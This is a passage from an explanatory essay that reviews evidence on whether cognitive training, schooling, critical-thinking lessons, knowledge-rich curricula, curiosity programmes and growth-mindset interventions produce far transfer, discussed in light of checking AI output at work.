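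Expectation may also explain some of the results. Normal lessons are demanding, but they don't create the excitement of a new computer programme, so the control group doesn't fully rule this out. A research assistant was also present during the training. A reader addressed as Professor Schalk, commenting on BOLD's *Working memory training in school*, an article about an earlier version of the study, pointed out that the teachers knew which classes had received the training and also recommended children for the academic track. Their knowledge could have inflated the difference in school choice, but it is less likely to explain the test scores, because the testers didn't know which classes had trained.

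The evidence is also weaker than one might expect from a study of 572 children. Berger and colleagues randomised only 31 classes, and they learned the secondary-school choices of just 393 of the children, although the dropout rate was the same in both groups. When they corrected for the number of tests they had run, the reading gain was no longer significant. With a stricter correction, the gain on Raven's matrices was not significant either.

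Even taken at face value, the results don't show a rise in general mental ability. The training was mostly visual and spatial, and the gains were in geometry and on Raven's matrices, which both require visual reasoning. Arithmetic didn't improve, and neither did the harder of two verbal memory tasks. This pattern partly fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of shared elements, because performance improved where the new task resembled the games. The switch to a different school track is harder to explain that way.

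Other research provides limited evidence on whether the findings would hold up elsewhere. Berger and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had put working-memory training into ordinary lessons, and those had lost many children after a few months or had not followed them for long. According to BOLD, earlier meta-analyses found no far transfer at follow-ups averaging about five months after training. That counts against a delayed benefit, though most of the gains in Mainz would have been hard to see so soon. A good replication would involve many more classes, give the control classes an equally novel computer programme, and use school records and exams that the children's own teachers don't mark.

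### Twenty years after brain training for older adults

The ACTIVE trial in the United States has followed people for far longer. Between 1998 and 1999, it enrolled 2,802 people aged 65 and over and randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or mental speed, or to no training. Each kind of training took up to ten sessions of about an hour over five or six weeks. In the speed exercise, people identified an object in the centre of a screen while also spotting another towards the edge, and the images appeared for shorter and shorter times (NIH, *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia*, 2026). Some of those who completed at least eight sessions were randomly chosen to receive booster sessions about one and three years later.

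The early gains were near transfer. Immediately after training, 87 percent of the speed group, 74 percent of the reasoning group, and 26 percent of the memory group had reliably improved on tests of the skill they had practiced. The speed and reasoning groups still had an advantage in their own area ten years later, so the effects of training don't always fade, even in old age.

Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, used health-insurance claims to identify which of 2,021 participants had been diagnosed with dementia by 2019. Nearly half of the control group had been. None of the three kinds of training made a statistically significant difference overall, but people who had speed training and boosters had a 25 percent lower rate of diagnosis than the control group (confidence interval 5 to 41 percent). Speed training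 without boosters had no effect.

News reports concentrated on the 25 percent. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, the statistician Baptiste Leurent objected that this comparison is unfair. People had to finish most of the first course to qualify for boosters, so the booster group excluded anyone who had become too ill to attend, while the control group included everyone. He also noted that Coe and colleagues compared six subgroups with the control group without adjusting for the number of comparisons. If the six comparisons were independent and training did nothing, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 26 percent.

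Coe and colleagues report a fairer comparison among people who qualified for boosters after speed training. Those who received boosters had a 19 percent lower rate of dementia diagnosis than those left out at random, with a confidence interval from 34 percent lower to no difference. This is a reason to run another trial, but it is weak evidence of a benefit. Delaying dementia would be very valuable, and it would be a surprising case of far transfer from a visual exercise to health. It still wouldn't show that training can make a healthy young person better at reasoning.

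### What a year of school does to IQ

School lasts much longer than any training programme, so it has a better chance of changing general mental ability. People with more education have higher IQs on average, but this could be because people with higher IQs stay in education longer. To test whether schooling itself raises IQ, researchers look for situations in which something other than ability decides how long people spend at school.

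Norway created a natural experiment when it raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Areas introduced the change at different times between 1955 and 1972, in an order that was close to random, so boys of similar age had to stay at school longer in some places than in others. Nearly all of them later took an IQ test for military service at 19. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, cite an analysis of more than 100,000 of these men, which estimated that each extra year of school had raised IQ by 3.7 points, or about 0.25 SD.

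In 2018, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined the Norwegian result with others, covering 42 data sets and over 600,000 people. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* summarises their estimates for three kinds of study.

| What researchers compared | Gain from one extra year |
|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 IQ points |
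| People who had to stay at school for longer after a change in the law and people who didn't | 2.06 IQ points |
| People with more and less higher education who had similar IQ scores beforehand | 1.20 IQ points |

The first two comparisons are good natural experiments, because a child's birthday or place of birth has little to do with ability. The third is weaker. Suppose two 18-year-olds both score 110 on an IQ test, but one had a bad day and would normally score 114. She may have better school marks and be more likely to go to university. If they take another test at 25, she will probably score higher than the other, even if university did not raise her IQ. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* finds a smaller benefit from higher education after allowing for this kind of measurement error.

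Genetic data, like the natural experiments, suggest that schooling raises intelligence. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses inherited variants associated with longer schooling as a rough substitute for random assignment. It estimates that each additional year of education raises intelligence by 0.16 SD, or 2.4 IQ points, and also finds that higher intelligence leads to more education.

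A year at school raises IQ scores by a few points, which is more than brain training achieves in trials with active controls. It also takes many hundreds of hours of lessons, compared with 25 lessons in the Mainz study and about ten hours in the ACTIVE trial. Sala and colleagues argued that if years of demanding schoolwork have only a modest effect on general ability, a few weeks of cognitive training are unlikely to do much.

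### Better at everything, or at many things?

An IQ score can rise without a rise in general mental ability, because it adds up the results of several smaller tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic, memory for a story and pattern completion. If school improved whatever these tests have in common, pupils should do better on all of them, especially those that depend most on general ability. But the total score would also rise if school taught vocabulary, arithmetic and a few ways of remembering things as separate skills.

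Ritchie, Bates and Deary tried to distinguish these possibilities using data on 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. Among people with similar scores at 11, those with more schooling did better on the later tests. A model in which schooling improved specific skills fitted the results better than one in which it raised general ability. Schooling was not randomly assigned, and the comparison relies on a single childhood test, so the study has the same weakness as the studies of higher education. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the Norwegian result as proof that schooling improves thinking in general.

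Schooling could plausibly have wider effects. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that knowledge gives people better strategies for reasoning and remembering, and that school demands more of working memory than most jobs a teenager could get. Some of the gain may be skill at taking tests, which is of little use to an employer.

School may also train people to concentrate for longer. In a 2022 working paper, Brown, Kaur, Kingdon and Schofield called this ability cognitive endurance and tested whether practice improves it among about 1,600 primary-school pupils in India. They randomly gave some children extra time for sustained, effortful thinking during the school day, either on mathematics problems or on demanding games with no academic content. Children usually do worse towards the end of a long test than at the start. Both kinds of practice reduced this decline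 by 22 percent, whether the test involved listening, schoolwork or reasoning puzzles, and raised school performance by 0.09 SD.

The result for the games matters more here because the games shared no subject matter with the school's tests. The children apparently carried over an ability to keep going rather than a better way of solving problems. The effect on school performance was small. The children's schools had also given them few chances to practise concentrating, so pupils who already do a lot of independent work might gain less. The Mainz trial is some evidence against this kind of transfer, since memory training there had no effect on a test of sustained attention.

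Gobet and Sala write that far-transfer effects "do not exist". The best evidence supports them on short courses that aim to improve reasoning through memory games, chess or music, although the Mainz result is an unexplained exception. Their claim goes too far as a rule about all human learning, because the Indian experiment found benefits on tasks quite unlike the training, and schooling raises scores on some tests that few teachers prepare pupils for. But much of the IQ gain from schooling could be the sum of many instances of near transfer, from lessons in many subjects to the many small tests that make up an IQ score. Even then, schooling would leave people better prepared for a wide range of jobs, because they would have learned many different things.

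## Critical thinking and the knowledge it depends on

Anyone who uses AI at work has to decide which answers to trust, so career advice about AI nearly always recommends critical thinking. But a person can habitually question claims without knowing good rules for checking them. Even someone with both the habit and the rules may lack the knowledge to spot a bad claim in a particular field.

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had questioned the output, but he checked it poorly, by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real. It answered yes. Looking the decisions up in a legal database would have shown that they didn't exist, and someone with no legal training can do that.

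The check would miss other errors. A chatbot might cite a real court decision that depended on a fact missing from the client's case. In medicine, it might suggest a common painkiller at the usual dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing. A careful layperson can confirm that the decision exists and that the dose is normal, and may feel reassured. A lawyer or doctor who knows the field would see the problem. As AI makes fewer crude mistakes, a larger share of the remaining ones will probably be of this sort, although a second AI system may catch some.

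### What courses in critical thinking achieve

In 2015, Philip Abrami and colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments on teaching critical thinking. Across 341 results from standardised tests of general critical thinking, the average gain was 0.30 SD, enough to lift a student from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, also lists averages for other outcomes.

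| What the test measured | Average gain | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| General critical thinking | 0.30 SD | 341 |
| Critical thinking in the subject taught | 0.57 SD | 97 |
| Disposition to think critically | 0.23 SD | 25 |
| Knowledge of the subject | 0.33 SD | 140 |

On average, students gained nearly twice as much on tests in the subject they had studied as on general ones. These averages come from different sets of studies, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much carries over. Schoute and Alexander's *A Critical Analysis of Critical Thinking Interventions in Higher Education* describes two studies in which the same students took both kinds of test. One taught critical thinking within a physics course on electricity and magnetism, and the other within political science. In both, students improved more on the test in their own subject.

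Even a general test of critical thinking resembles the lesson much more than working life does. Students usually take it soon after the course, and, like any classroom quiz, it cues them to use what they were taught.

Longer courses didn't produce larger gains. The average gain was 0.66 SD for courses of up to two days and 0.23 SD for those lasting more than a semester. However, only 13 results came from the shortest courses, and the differences between durations were not statistically significant. The average may have been higher for short courses because researchers can more easily fit a brief lesson to a test.

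More recent meta-analyses don't settle the matter. Sa'idah (2026) combined 19 studies of mathematics and statistics teaching and found an average gain in critical thinking of 1.03 SD, more than three times Abrami's figure. But the lessons ranged from problem-based learning to teaching in virtual worlds, and chance explains less than 10 percent of the variation between results. An average of such different studies is a poor guide to what any one method would achieve.

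The quality of the underlying research is a wider problem. Of the 45 studies of university courses that Schoute and Alexander reviewed, 24 measured critical thinking only by asking students about themselves, and just four were clearly true experiments. *The effects of teaching strategies on learning to think critically* (Oxman, Nsangi and colleagues, 2024) examined 326 systematic reviews of methods that schools might use to teach critical thinking. In 93 percent of them, the reviewers had not assessed the risk of bias in the original studies.

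Nsangi and Oxman had earlier run one of the best trials in the field, in 120 Ugandan primary schools. It taught children a narrow set of rules for judging claims about medical treatments, for example that one person's recovery doesn't prove a remedy works. After a term of lessons, 69 percent passed a test of these rules, compared with 27 percent in schools without the lessons. A year later, the figures were 80 and 52 percent. The researchers had written the test to match the lessons, so this was near transfer, but the benefit lasted, and the children applied the rules to treatments the lessons hadn't covered.

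Rules for checking sources are also narrow and teachable. Professional fact-checkers who land on an unfamiliar website soon leave it to check what others say about who runs it, a practice called lateral reading. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 studies of lessons in judging sources, half of which took 90 minutes or less. The average gain was 0.42 SD, and lessons in lateral reading produced the largest, 0.55 SD. But students improved more in their knowledge of sources (0.52 SD) and their searching (0.51 SD) than in their credibility judgements (0.29 SD).

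Fendt and colleagues consider publication bias unlikely, and one correction lowered their average only to 0.36 SD. However, another of their checks found that about half of the results were statistically significant, while the pattern of significant results implied a rate of only about 16 percent across all the tests researchers had run. A gap that wide usually means that null results are missing.

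Lateral reading could help a person check an AI system's citations. It works less well when the answer has no identifiable source, or when a trustworthy source doesn't support the conclusion. *Easier Said Than Taught* (2026), a review of college teaching, finds more broadly that teaching critical thinking within a subject improves performance in similar settings, but that transfer to new situations is "elusive".

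### Four years of college

In *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel combined 71 research reports published over 48 years. They estimated that four years of college would move a student from the 50th percentile in critical thinking to the 72nd, according to the American Educational Research Association's summary, *Study Snapshot*. That is a gain of nearly 0.6 SD, twice the average for a course in Abrami's meta-analysis.

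It is uncertain how much of this gain college causes. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) criticizes most studies for testing students at the start and end of college without a comparison group of non-students. Most people probably reason better at 22 than at 18 whether or not they attend college, so the estimate is likely too high.

Huber and Kuncel's more useful finding for a school or college deciding what to teach is that programmes that added instruction in general critical thinking did not produce larger gains in the long run. Nursing programmes are required to develop critical thinking, yet nursing students gained no more than others. This is compatible with Abrami's effect of 0.30 SD if the effect of a course fades, or if other students catch up through their ordinary studies. Either way, a positive result at the end of a semester doesn't show that graduates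 will think better because of the course. Huber also pointed out that time spent on this instruction is taken from reading, writing, mathematics and technical skills.

Gains in critical thinking at college shrank over the 48 years, even as interest in teaching it grew. Students may have begun to arrive with more of the skill, or colleges may have admitted more people who were unprepared to learn it, so Huber and Kuncel don't conclude that colleges got worse.

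A later OECD comparison of entering and finishing students in six education systems also found modest differences. The students took a test of critical thinking and written communication based on realistic documents. Conversable Economist's *Higher Education and Critical Thinking* (2022) reports that 58 percent of entering students and 47 percent of those about to finish scored in the lowest two of the test's five levels. Van Damme, an editor of the OECD report, said the gain was smaller than one could expect, given the importance universities attach to critical thinking. Some of the difference may have come from weaker students dropping out.

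### Reasoning rules that carry over

Some abstract rules do help people outside the lesson. The best evidence is about statistics, much of it from the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking About Everyday Problems* (1986), Fong, Krantz and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a small sample is a less reliable guide than a large one. The table compares their results with those of a 1991 follow-up by Fong and Nisbett, a 2015 study of training against cognitive biases by Carey Morewedge and colleagues, and a 2016 study of forecasting by Welton Chang and colleagues.

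| Training | Test | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics lesson of about 25 minutes | Written everyday problems, some on kinds of topic not used in the lesson | None | More and better statistical answers, with as much gain on new kinds of topic |
| Statistics lesson using only sports or only ability testing (1991) | Problems in the other field | Two weeks | Smaller gain than in the practised field, but still a gain |
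| One-semester statistics course | Telephone survey about sport | Last week of the course | Statistical answers rose from 16% to 37% on one question and from 50% to 70% on another; no change on two more |
| One computer game or video about biases | Questions in new contexts and formats | Two months | Bias at least 24% lower after the game and 19% after the video |
| Forecasting course of under an hour | Probabilities for real political and economic events | The following months | Forecasts 6–11% more accurate than the control group's |

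The telephone survey is the most convincing of the statistics tests, because nothing about it reminded the students of their course. A researcher called one random group in the first week of term and another in the last, and presented the survey as a study of opinions on sport. Among other things, the researcher asked why the baseball player named Rookie of the Year usually does worse the next year. A typical answer was that success had made him lazy, while a good statistical answer was that he had probably been unusually lucky and his next year would be closer to normal.

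Another question was why the best batting average two weeks into a season is around .450, when nobody sustains that for a whole season. Suppose each player in a group has a 30 percent chance of a hit each time he bats. After 40 attempts, about three in a hundred of them would average .450 or better by luck. After 500 attempts, the chance of any one player doing so is practically zero. A student who has learned from coin tosses that small samples vary more than large ones can use that rule on baseball, hospital death rates or a fund manager's record.

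But even at the end of the course, 63 percent of students answered the rookie question without using statistics. Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, made the same objection to the two-week study, that training improved the average but most trained students failed to apply what they had learned.

Part of the difficulty was again noticing that the rule applied. Fong and colleagues asked undergraduates why a traveller who has a superb meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she goes back. Only 5 percent of those with no statistics course mentioned chance. In a version where the diner picked his first dish by dropping a pencil on a menu he couldn't read, 50 percent did. Eighty percent of scientists at a research laboratory mentioned chance without that clue. The scientists had taken many statistics courses, but they probably also differed from the students in ability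 and in years of practice with data.

The subject people study in depth also affects which rules of reasoning they pick up. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), tested graduate students on everyday problems. Psychology and medical students became much better at statistical reasoning and at seeing when a comparison was unfair. Law, psychology and medical students all improved at problems about "if" and "only if". Chemistry students didn't improve at any of these. Chemists can usually control their experiments tightly, so they may have less need to reason about messy samples of people.

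In Morewedge's games, players made decisions, learned about the biases in their choices, and practised avoiding them. One of these was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Because people are on their guard when they know they are being tested for bias, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge ran a study in 2019 in which 290 graduate business students worked on a case without being told it was connected to the training. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students who had already trained were less likely to choose the option that fitted their first hunch. The timetable determined who trained first, so the order was not random, and both the training and the case were part of a business education. Still, the test was closer to a real decision than almost any other in the field.

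The forecasting course taught people to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before, and then adjust for the details. Chang and colleagues found a benefit in each of four yearly tournaments, on questions as varied as elections, wars and commodity prices. The task was always to estimate the probability of an event, so the trained forecasters never had to work out when to use what they had learned. People who make forecasts at work would be in much the same position, so the course is a promising model for vocational training. The tournament results are weaker evidence that forecasting lessons at school would improve judgement in jobs that seldom involve explicit probabilities.

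### The case for teaching knowledge

Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist at the University of Virginia, argues that how well people think depends on what they are thinking about. According to The Hechinger Report, he holds that some principles of logic apply in every subject, such as that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, but that students typically fail to use even these in new situations. Knowledge helps people recognise the underlying structure of a problem, and judging a claim often means comparing it with facts they already know. Willingham therefore recommends deciding what good thinking requires in each subject, such as history, and teaching it along with the subject's content.

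André Tricot and John Sweller made the stronger claim in 2014 that teaching general ways of solving problems, such as working backwards from a goal, adds little because everybody acquires them anyway. They distinguish knowledge that humans evolved to pick up without lessons, such as how to speak or recognise faces, from knowledge that schools exist to teach, such as algebra, and they put general problem-solving in the first group. In their view, experts differ from novices in having a large store of knowledge about one field. Their best example is chess, in which masters can reproduce a position from a real game after a few seconds' look but lose most of their advantage over weaker players when the pieces are placed at random.

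The argument explains why a person can be critical in one field and credulous in another, and it fits the larger gains on subject-based tests. But it can't be the whole explanation. The law of large numbers is a general rule that people don't reliably pick up by themselves, and a short lesson on it improved their reasoning about topics the lesson didn't cover. Tricot and Sweller might call statistics just another field of knowledge. If so, some fields are useful in many others, and schools have good reason to favour them.

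Hess concludes that AI gives schools no reason to change what they teach. He quotes a dean of education who said in 2006 that pupils no longer needed to learn the periodic table because they could look it up on Google. People now say much the same about AI. Hess replies that someone using AI to plan a mission to Mars must know enough about orbits, materials and nutrition to ask the right questions, and that people can't spot errors in a subject they don't understand. He adds that literature, history and science give pupils plenty of practice in solving problems and working together.

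Hess makes a stronger case that knowledge is useful than he does for which knowledge to teach. Somebody checking an AI system's legal research needs to know law, and a good lesson on Civil War battles won't teach them that. He answers that nobody can predict which jobs today's pupils will have, so a broad base of knowledge is safer than training for particular jobs. He notes that in 2000 a US commission named computer programming and technical support among the "hottest" jobs in information technology, and that both did badly soon afterwards. Teaching a broad base is a reasonable bet, but he admits that he has no long-term data comparing graduates who had more academic content with those who had less.

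Supporters of skills curricula have a fair reply in Digital Promise's *AI Creates an Opportunity to Prioritize Durable Skill Building* (2026), which argues that when answers are easy to get, pupils need practice in interpreting and evaluating them. The American education nonprofit still sees a need for knowledge. It recommends AI tools that supply background and prompt pupils to look at a question from several points of view, and warns developers against tools that do the thinking for the pupil. Its position is closer to Hess's than the slogans on either side suggest, though it offers no trial showing that such tools build a lasting skill.

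Years of advanced study didn't teach the chemistry students rules that their subject seldom required, which supports this reply. Abrami's comparisons of teaching methods also support it. Students gained 0.38 SD on average when teachers combined general principles with subject lessons, 0.26 SD when they taught the principles alone, and 0.23 SD when they taught the subject and left the principles implicit. The differences were not statistically significant, but they don't support the idea that good subject teaching is enough to develop critical thinking.

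### Do knowledge-rich lessons pass the same test?

If critical-thinking courses are judged by far transfer, teaching knowledge should be too. Advocates of knowledge claim that learning about many topics makes children better readers in general. One reason for the claim is a well-known 1988 experiment by Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie, in which 64 pupils aged about 13 read an account of part of a baseball game, then acted it out with wooden figures. Weak readers who knew a lot about baseball understood the account better than strong readers who knew little. Knowledge clearly helps with a text on the same topic, but that is near transfer. To show far transfer, a knowledge-rich curriculum would have to raise reading scores on topics the school didn't teach.

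Core Knowledge is an American curriculum that sets out what children should learn each year in history, science, literature and the arts. David Grissmer and colleagues, including Willingham, evaluated it in 2023 using nine Colorado charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. The schools chose among 2,310 kindergarten applicants by lottery because they had too few places. Between the third and sixth grades, lottery winners scored 0.24 SD higher than the other applicants on state reading and English tests. Because many winners went to other schools, Grissmer and colleagues estimate the effect of attending at 0.47 SD.

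This is a large gain on tests not designed to match the curriculum, three to six years after the children started. But the lottery assigned children to schools, and a charter school may also have different teachers, discipline and classmates. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the curriculum from that of the rest of the school. Most applicants came from middle- and high-income districts, where families who lose a lottery have other options, and the researchers had to use a new method to correct for the bias this caused. Gains were larger still at the one school in a low-income district, but a single school is weak evidence for a general claim. The children were also still attending when they took the tests, so the study couldn't measure whether the gains fade after children leave.

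James Kim's trials better isolate the effect of the lessons, because they add a specific programme to ordinary schools. In the 30-school trial mentioned earlier, which also raised mathematics scores, first-graders learned how animals survive, then went on to investigate dinosaur extinction and living systems. Each year's topics reused ideas and vocabulary from the year before. Kim and colleagues reported in 2024 that pupils who received all three years of lessons scored 0.14 SD higher in science reading than those who received only the third year, and 0.11 SD higher on a general reading test. The difference in general reading persisted fourteen months later, at 0.12 SD.

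An effect of 0.12 SD would lift a child only from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. It is still good evidence of some transfer to untaught topics, because the schools were randomly assigned and the test was general. The pupils might have understood more because they knew more words, or because they had learned how to connect ideas in informational texts. The lessons taught both, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of knowledge from that of skill.

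There is little evidence for the benefits of knowledge beyond these results. Better reading would help people check AI output in many jobs, but neither trial tested whether pupils became better at spotting false claims, either at school or as adults at work. The Ugandan lessons have stronger evidence than Core Knowledge for teaching pupils to judge claims, though knowledge-rich lessons have the better case for improving general reading. A school can do both, since the rules for judging a medical trial take one term to teach and children can practise them in science lessons for years afterwards.

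## Curiosity and persistence

Even people who know how to check claims do so only if they care enough, so advice about AI usually lists curiosity alongside critical thinking, and often adds persistence. Because curiosity and persistence are traits, they might avoid the problem of transfer, but only if they carry over from one field to another and teaching can permanently increase them.

### A general appetite or a set of interests

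A child may be curious for a minute because a teacher has posed a puzzle, or for years about a single subject. Employers who say they want curious people usually mean a broader readiness to ask questions about whatever comes up. Momentary curiosity is easy to produce and helps learning, since children remember the answer to a trivia question better if they wanted to know it. Interest in one subject can also be powerful. BOLD's *Curiosity* gives the example of an eight-year-old dinosaur enthusiast who knows more about the Jurassic period than most adults. That interest may not extend to other subjects, and the same child could easily be bored by fractions.

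In 1994 the economist George Loewenstein proposed that people become curious when they notice a gap in what they know. Someone who can name the capitals of 47 American states is more likely to be bothered by the missing ones than someone who can name only three. On this theory, curiosity depends partly on knowledge and so varies from field to field. An auditor may wonder about a figure in an AI-written financial summary that a newcomer would overlook, even if the newcomer is very curious about other things.

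The theory may also explain a problem in British classrooms. According to the *Curious Brain Evaluation Report* (2024), teachers who tried curiosity-based methods in primary schools had difficulties with pupils of lower ability or limited cultural capital. But they also had difficulties with non-native speakers of English, so language may have been part of the problem.

### Curiosity lessons in Turkish primary schools

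The most informative trials of curiosity teaching took place in poor neighbourhoods of southern Turkey, in the province of Mersin in 2018–19 and in neighbouring Adana in 2021–22. *Nurturing Childhood Curiosity to Enhance Learning* (Alan and Mumcu, 2024) reports on both trials, which covered about 11,000 pupils, aged around nine, in 134 primary schools. Teachers volunteered for the programme, and the researchers then randomly chose 68 of the schools to receive it.

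The teachers learned to begin a new topic with a mystery, a surprise or a joke. They might show a short film about the mysteries of space before a lesson on the solar system. One teacher hid a piece of information about the phases of matter in her hair. They used these methods for most of a school year, mainly in science. Alan and Mumcu had also planned to include 27 middle schools, but dropped them after teachers there worried about having larger classes and a more demanding curriculum.

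To measure curiosity, the researchers brought eight booklets of surprising facts into each classroom, on topics such as space and sport. Each child received ten tokens, which could buy small gifts, and said how many they would give up for the booklet they most wanted. In most classrooms, the researchers then gave booklets to a random half of the children, regardless of their bids, so that trained and untrained classes received the same amount of information. A week later, they returned unannounced and tested everyone on the booklets' facts.

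The table shows how far pupils of the trained teachers were ahead of the other pupils. The later results cover only Mersin, where the researchers located 72 percent of the original pupils in local middle schools almost three years after the programme began.

| Outcome | End of the school year | About three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens offered for a booklet on any topic | 0.11 SD | Not repeated |
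| Tokens offered for a science-related booklet | 0.10 SD | Not repeated |
| Tokens offered for another booklet | No gain | Not repeated |
| Memory for science-related facts | 0.10 SD | 0.16 SD |
| Memory for other facts | 0.09 SD, borderline | 0.06 SD, not significant |
| Science test | 0.07 SD | 0.07 SD, not significant |
| Mathematics and Turkish tests | No significant gain | No significant gain |

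The effects are small. A gain of 0.07 SD would move a pupil from the 50th percentile in science to the 53rd. But the programme cost only $3.47 per pupil, according to *Nurturing Curiosity to Enhance Learning in Turkey*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Istanbul's primary schools took up the programme in 2023–24. Pupils still remembered more of the science facts after three years, even though schools were closed for a year and a half of that time. The three-year gain on the science test is as large as the original, but with only 50 schools in the follow-up it could be due to chance.

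Most of the gains were close to what the teachers had practised. Pupils offered more tokens for science booklets but no more for booklets on history, sport or cartoons, and their mathematics and Turkish didn't improve. This looks more like an interest in science than a general interest in learning. The best evidence of a broader effect is that pupils of trained teachers also remembered more of the non-science facts a week later, although this advantage had shrunk by the follow-up. Children apparently also learned from one another. Among those who got no booklet but had a friend with the one they wanted, pupils of trained teachers scored 0.17 SD higher than the rest.

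It's uncertain what the token bids measured. In the untrained schools, children who bid 1 SD more scored only about 0.04 SD higher on a standard curiosity questionnaire, but took about 0.23 SD more risk in an investment game. The programme also made children more tolerant of uncertainty, so some of the higher bids may have come from boldness, though boldness doesn't easily explain why only the bids for science booklets rose. Still, these two accepted measures of curiosity were barely correlated, which is a reason to doubt that they measure a single trait.

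The trial also doesn't show that the children themselves had changed for good. Their teachers had started giving more engaging lessons, and the children may have learned more science only because the lessons were better. The researchers didn't repeat the bidding after three years, so the later results in the table measure the children's knowledge but not their curiosity.

University of New England's *Ways to Stimulate Curiosity in Students, Children, and Others* (2022) lists other methods of raising curiosity covered by a meta-analysis, including mindfulness training and creating a mystery. A mystery can hold people's attention for an afternoon without making them more curious the following year, so an average gain in such experiments is weak evidence of lasting change unless they include a later test. In *Smartphone based program for enhancing curiosity and its associated virtues* (2025),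 a pilot trial, people who used an app became more curious about new sights and sounds than people on a waiting list. The app users' expectations could explain the gain, because the trial compared them only with people on a waiting list. BOLD also describes a review of programmes to increase pupils' motivation more generally. Nearly all had positive effects, but these were rarely large, and often the programmes only slowed a decline in motivation.

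### Grit and growth mindset

Educators promoted persistence and growth mindset much as they promoted curiosity, and researchers have tested both more thoroughly than curiosity. Perseverance towards long-term goals is called grit. A growth mindset is the belief that people can increase their intelligence or other abilities. This belief is supposed to make them work harder and recover from failure.

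One of the more encouraging results is on persistence. Alan, Teodora Boneva and Seda Ertac reported in 2019 on trials in which Turkish primary school teachers taught children that effort builds ability and that setbacks are part of learning. The children became more likely to keep working at a difficult task. Two and a half years later they were about 0.2 SD ahead in mathematics, a larger and broader effect than the curiosity programme had.

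The best-known test of growth mindset is a national trial that David Yeager and colleagues published in the same year, with about 12,000 American ninth-graders. An online lesson of less than an hour raised the grades of lower-achieving students by about 0.1 grade points. That is impressive for such a short lesson, but much less than supporters of growth mindset had promised. In *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students’ Academic Achievement?*, Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022) quote earlier claims of "large gains" and "striking effects". They add that Mindset Works, a company co-founded by the theory's originator, Carol Dweck, had sold its programme to schools for about a decade before receiving a $3.5 million federal grant to test whether the programme worked.

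The Hechinger Report's *Does growth mindset matter?* describes two meta-analyses with opposite messages that appeared in the same journal 21 days apart. Macnamara and Burgoyne wrote the sceptical one, which combined 63 studies covering 97,672 students.

| Studies included | Average effect on achievement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 63 | 0.05 SD | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| 13 in which students' mindsets changed as intended | 0.04 SD | −0.01 to 0.10 |
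| 6 of the highest quality | 0.02 SD | −0.06 to 0.10 |

The overall effect of growth mindset interventions was no longer significant after a correction for publication bias. Researchers with a financial incentive to find benefits were two and a half times as likely to report them. In 94 percent of the interventions, the groups differed in more than the mindset lesson. For instance, students who heard that intelligence can grow often also heard encouragement to work harder, which alone might have helped.

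Burnette and colleagues' *A systematic review and meta-analysis of growth mindset interventions* (2023) took a more favourable view. It examined whether the lessons worked better for the groups that researchers expected to benefit most, and when teachers or researchers delivered them as planned. Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023) defended this approach in *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*, arguing that meta-analysts should ask how much effects vary, and for whom, instead of whether there is an effect.

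The two sides disagree mainly about how to choose those groups. In their reply, *A Spotlight on Bias in the Growth Mindset Intervention Literature*, Macnamara and Burgoyne (2023) object that Burnette and colleagues relied on whichever group the original researchers had singled out. These were poor students in one study, students with a fixed mindset in another, and women in a third, a laboratory experiment. Researchers who look at many groups and then emphasise the one that improved will find a benefit even if the lesson does nothing. Macnamara and Burgoyne had chosen 11 characteristics of students and studies in advance, including poverty and academic risk. None of those that are important according to the theory made a significant difference.

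Tipton's group reanalysed the sceptics' data and found a benefit for students at risk of low grades. Macnamara and Burgoyne answer that the reanalysis changed the data for 22 of the 63 studies, often without explanation. They also point out that a speakers' bureau offers Yeager, one of Tipton's co-authors, for paid talks on growth mindset.

The sceptics' objection to groups chosen afterwards is sound, but it doesn't apply to Yeager's national trial, where researchers specified in advance that they would look at lower-achieving students. The two sides' estimates are also closer than their conclusions suggest. If a third of students gained 0.12 SD and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.04 SD, close to what the sceptics found. A school could reasonably spend an hour on such a lesson, but there is little reason to expect it to make students persist at unfamiliar work as adults.

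### How long the gains last

Some economists argue that programmes change people's lives mainly by improving character and social skills, because gains in test scores often disappear. The usual example is the Perry Preschool Project, an American programme of the 1960s. The children's gains in IQ faded to almost nothing within a few years, yet as adults they earned more and committed fewer crimes. If dispositions last longer than knowledge, a small early gain in curiosity could be worth more than a larger one in mathematics.

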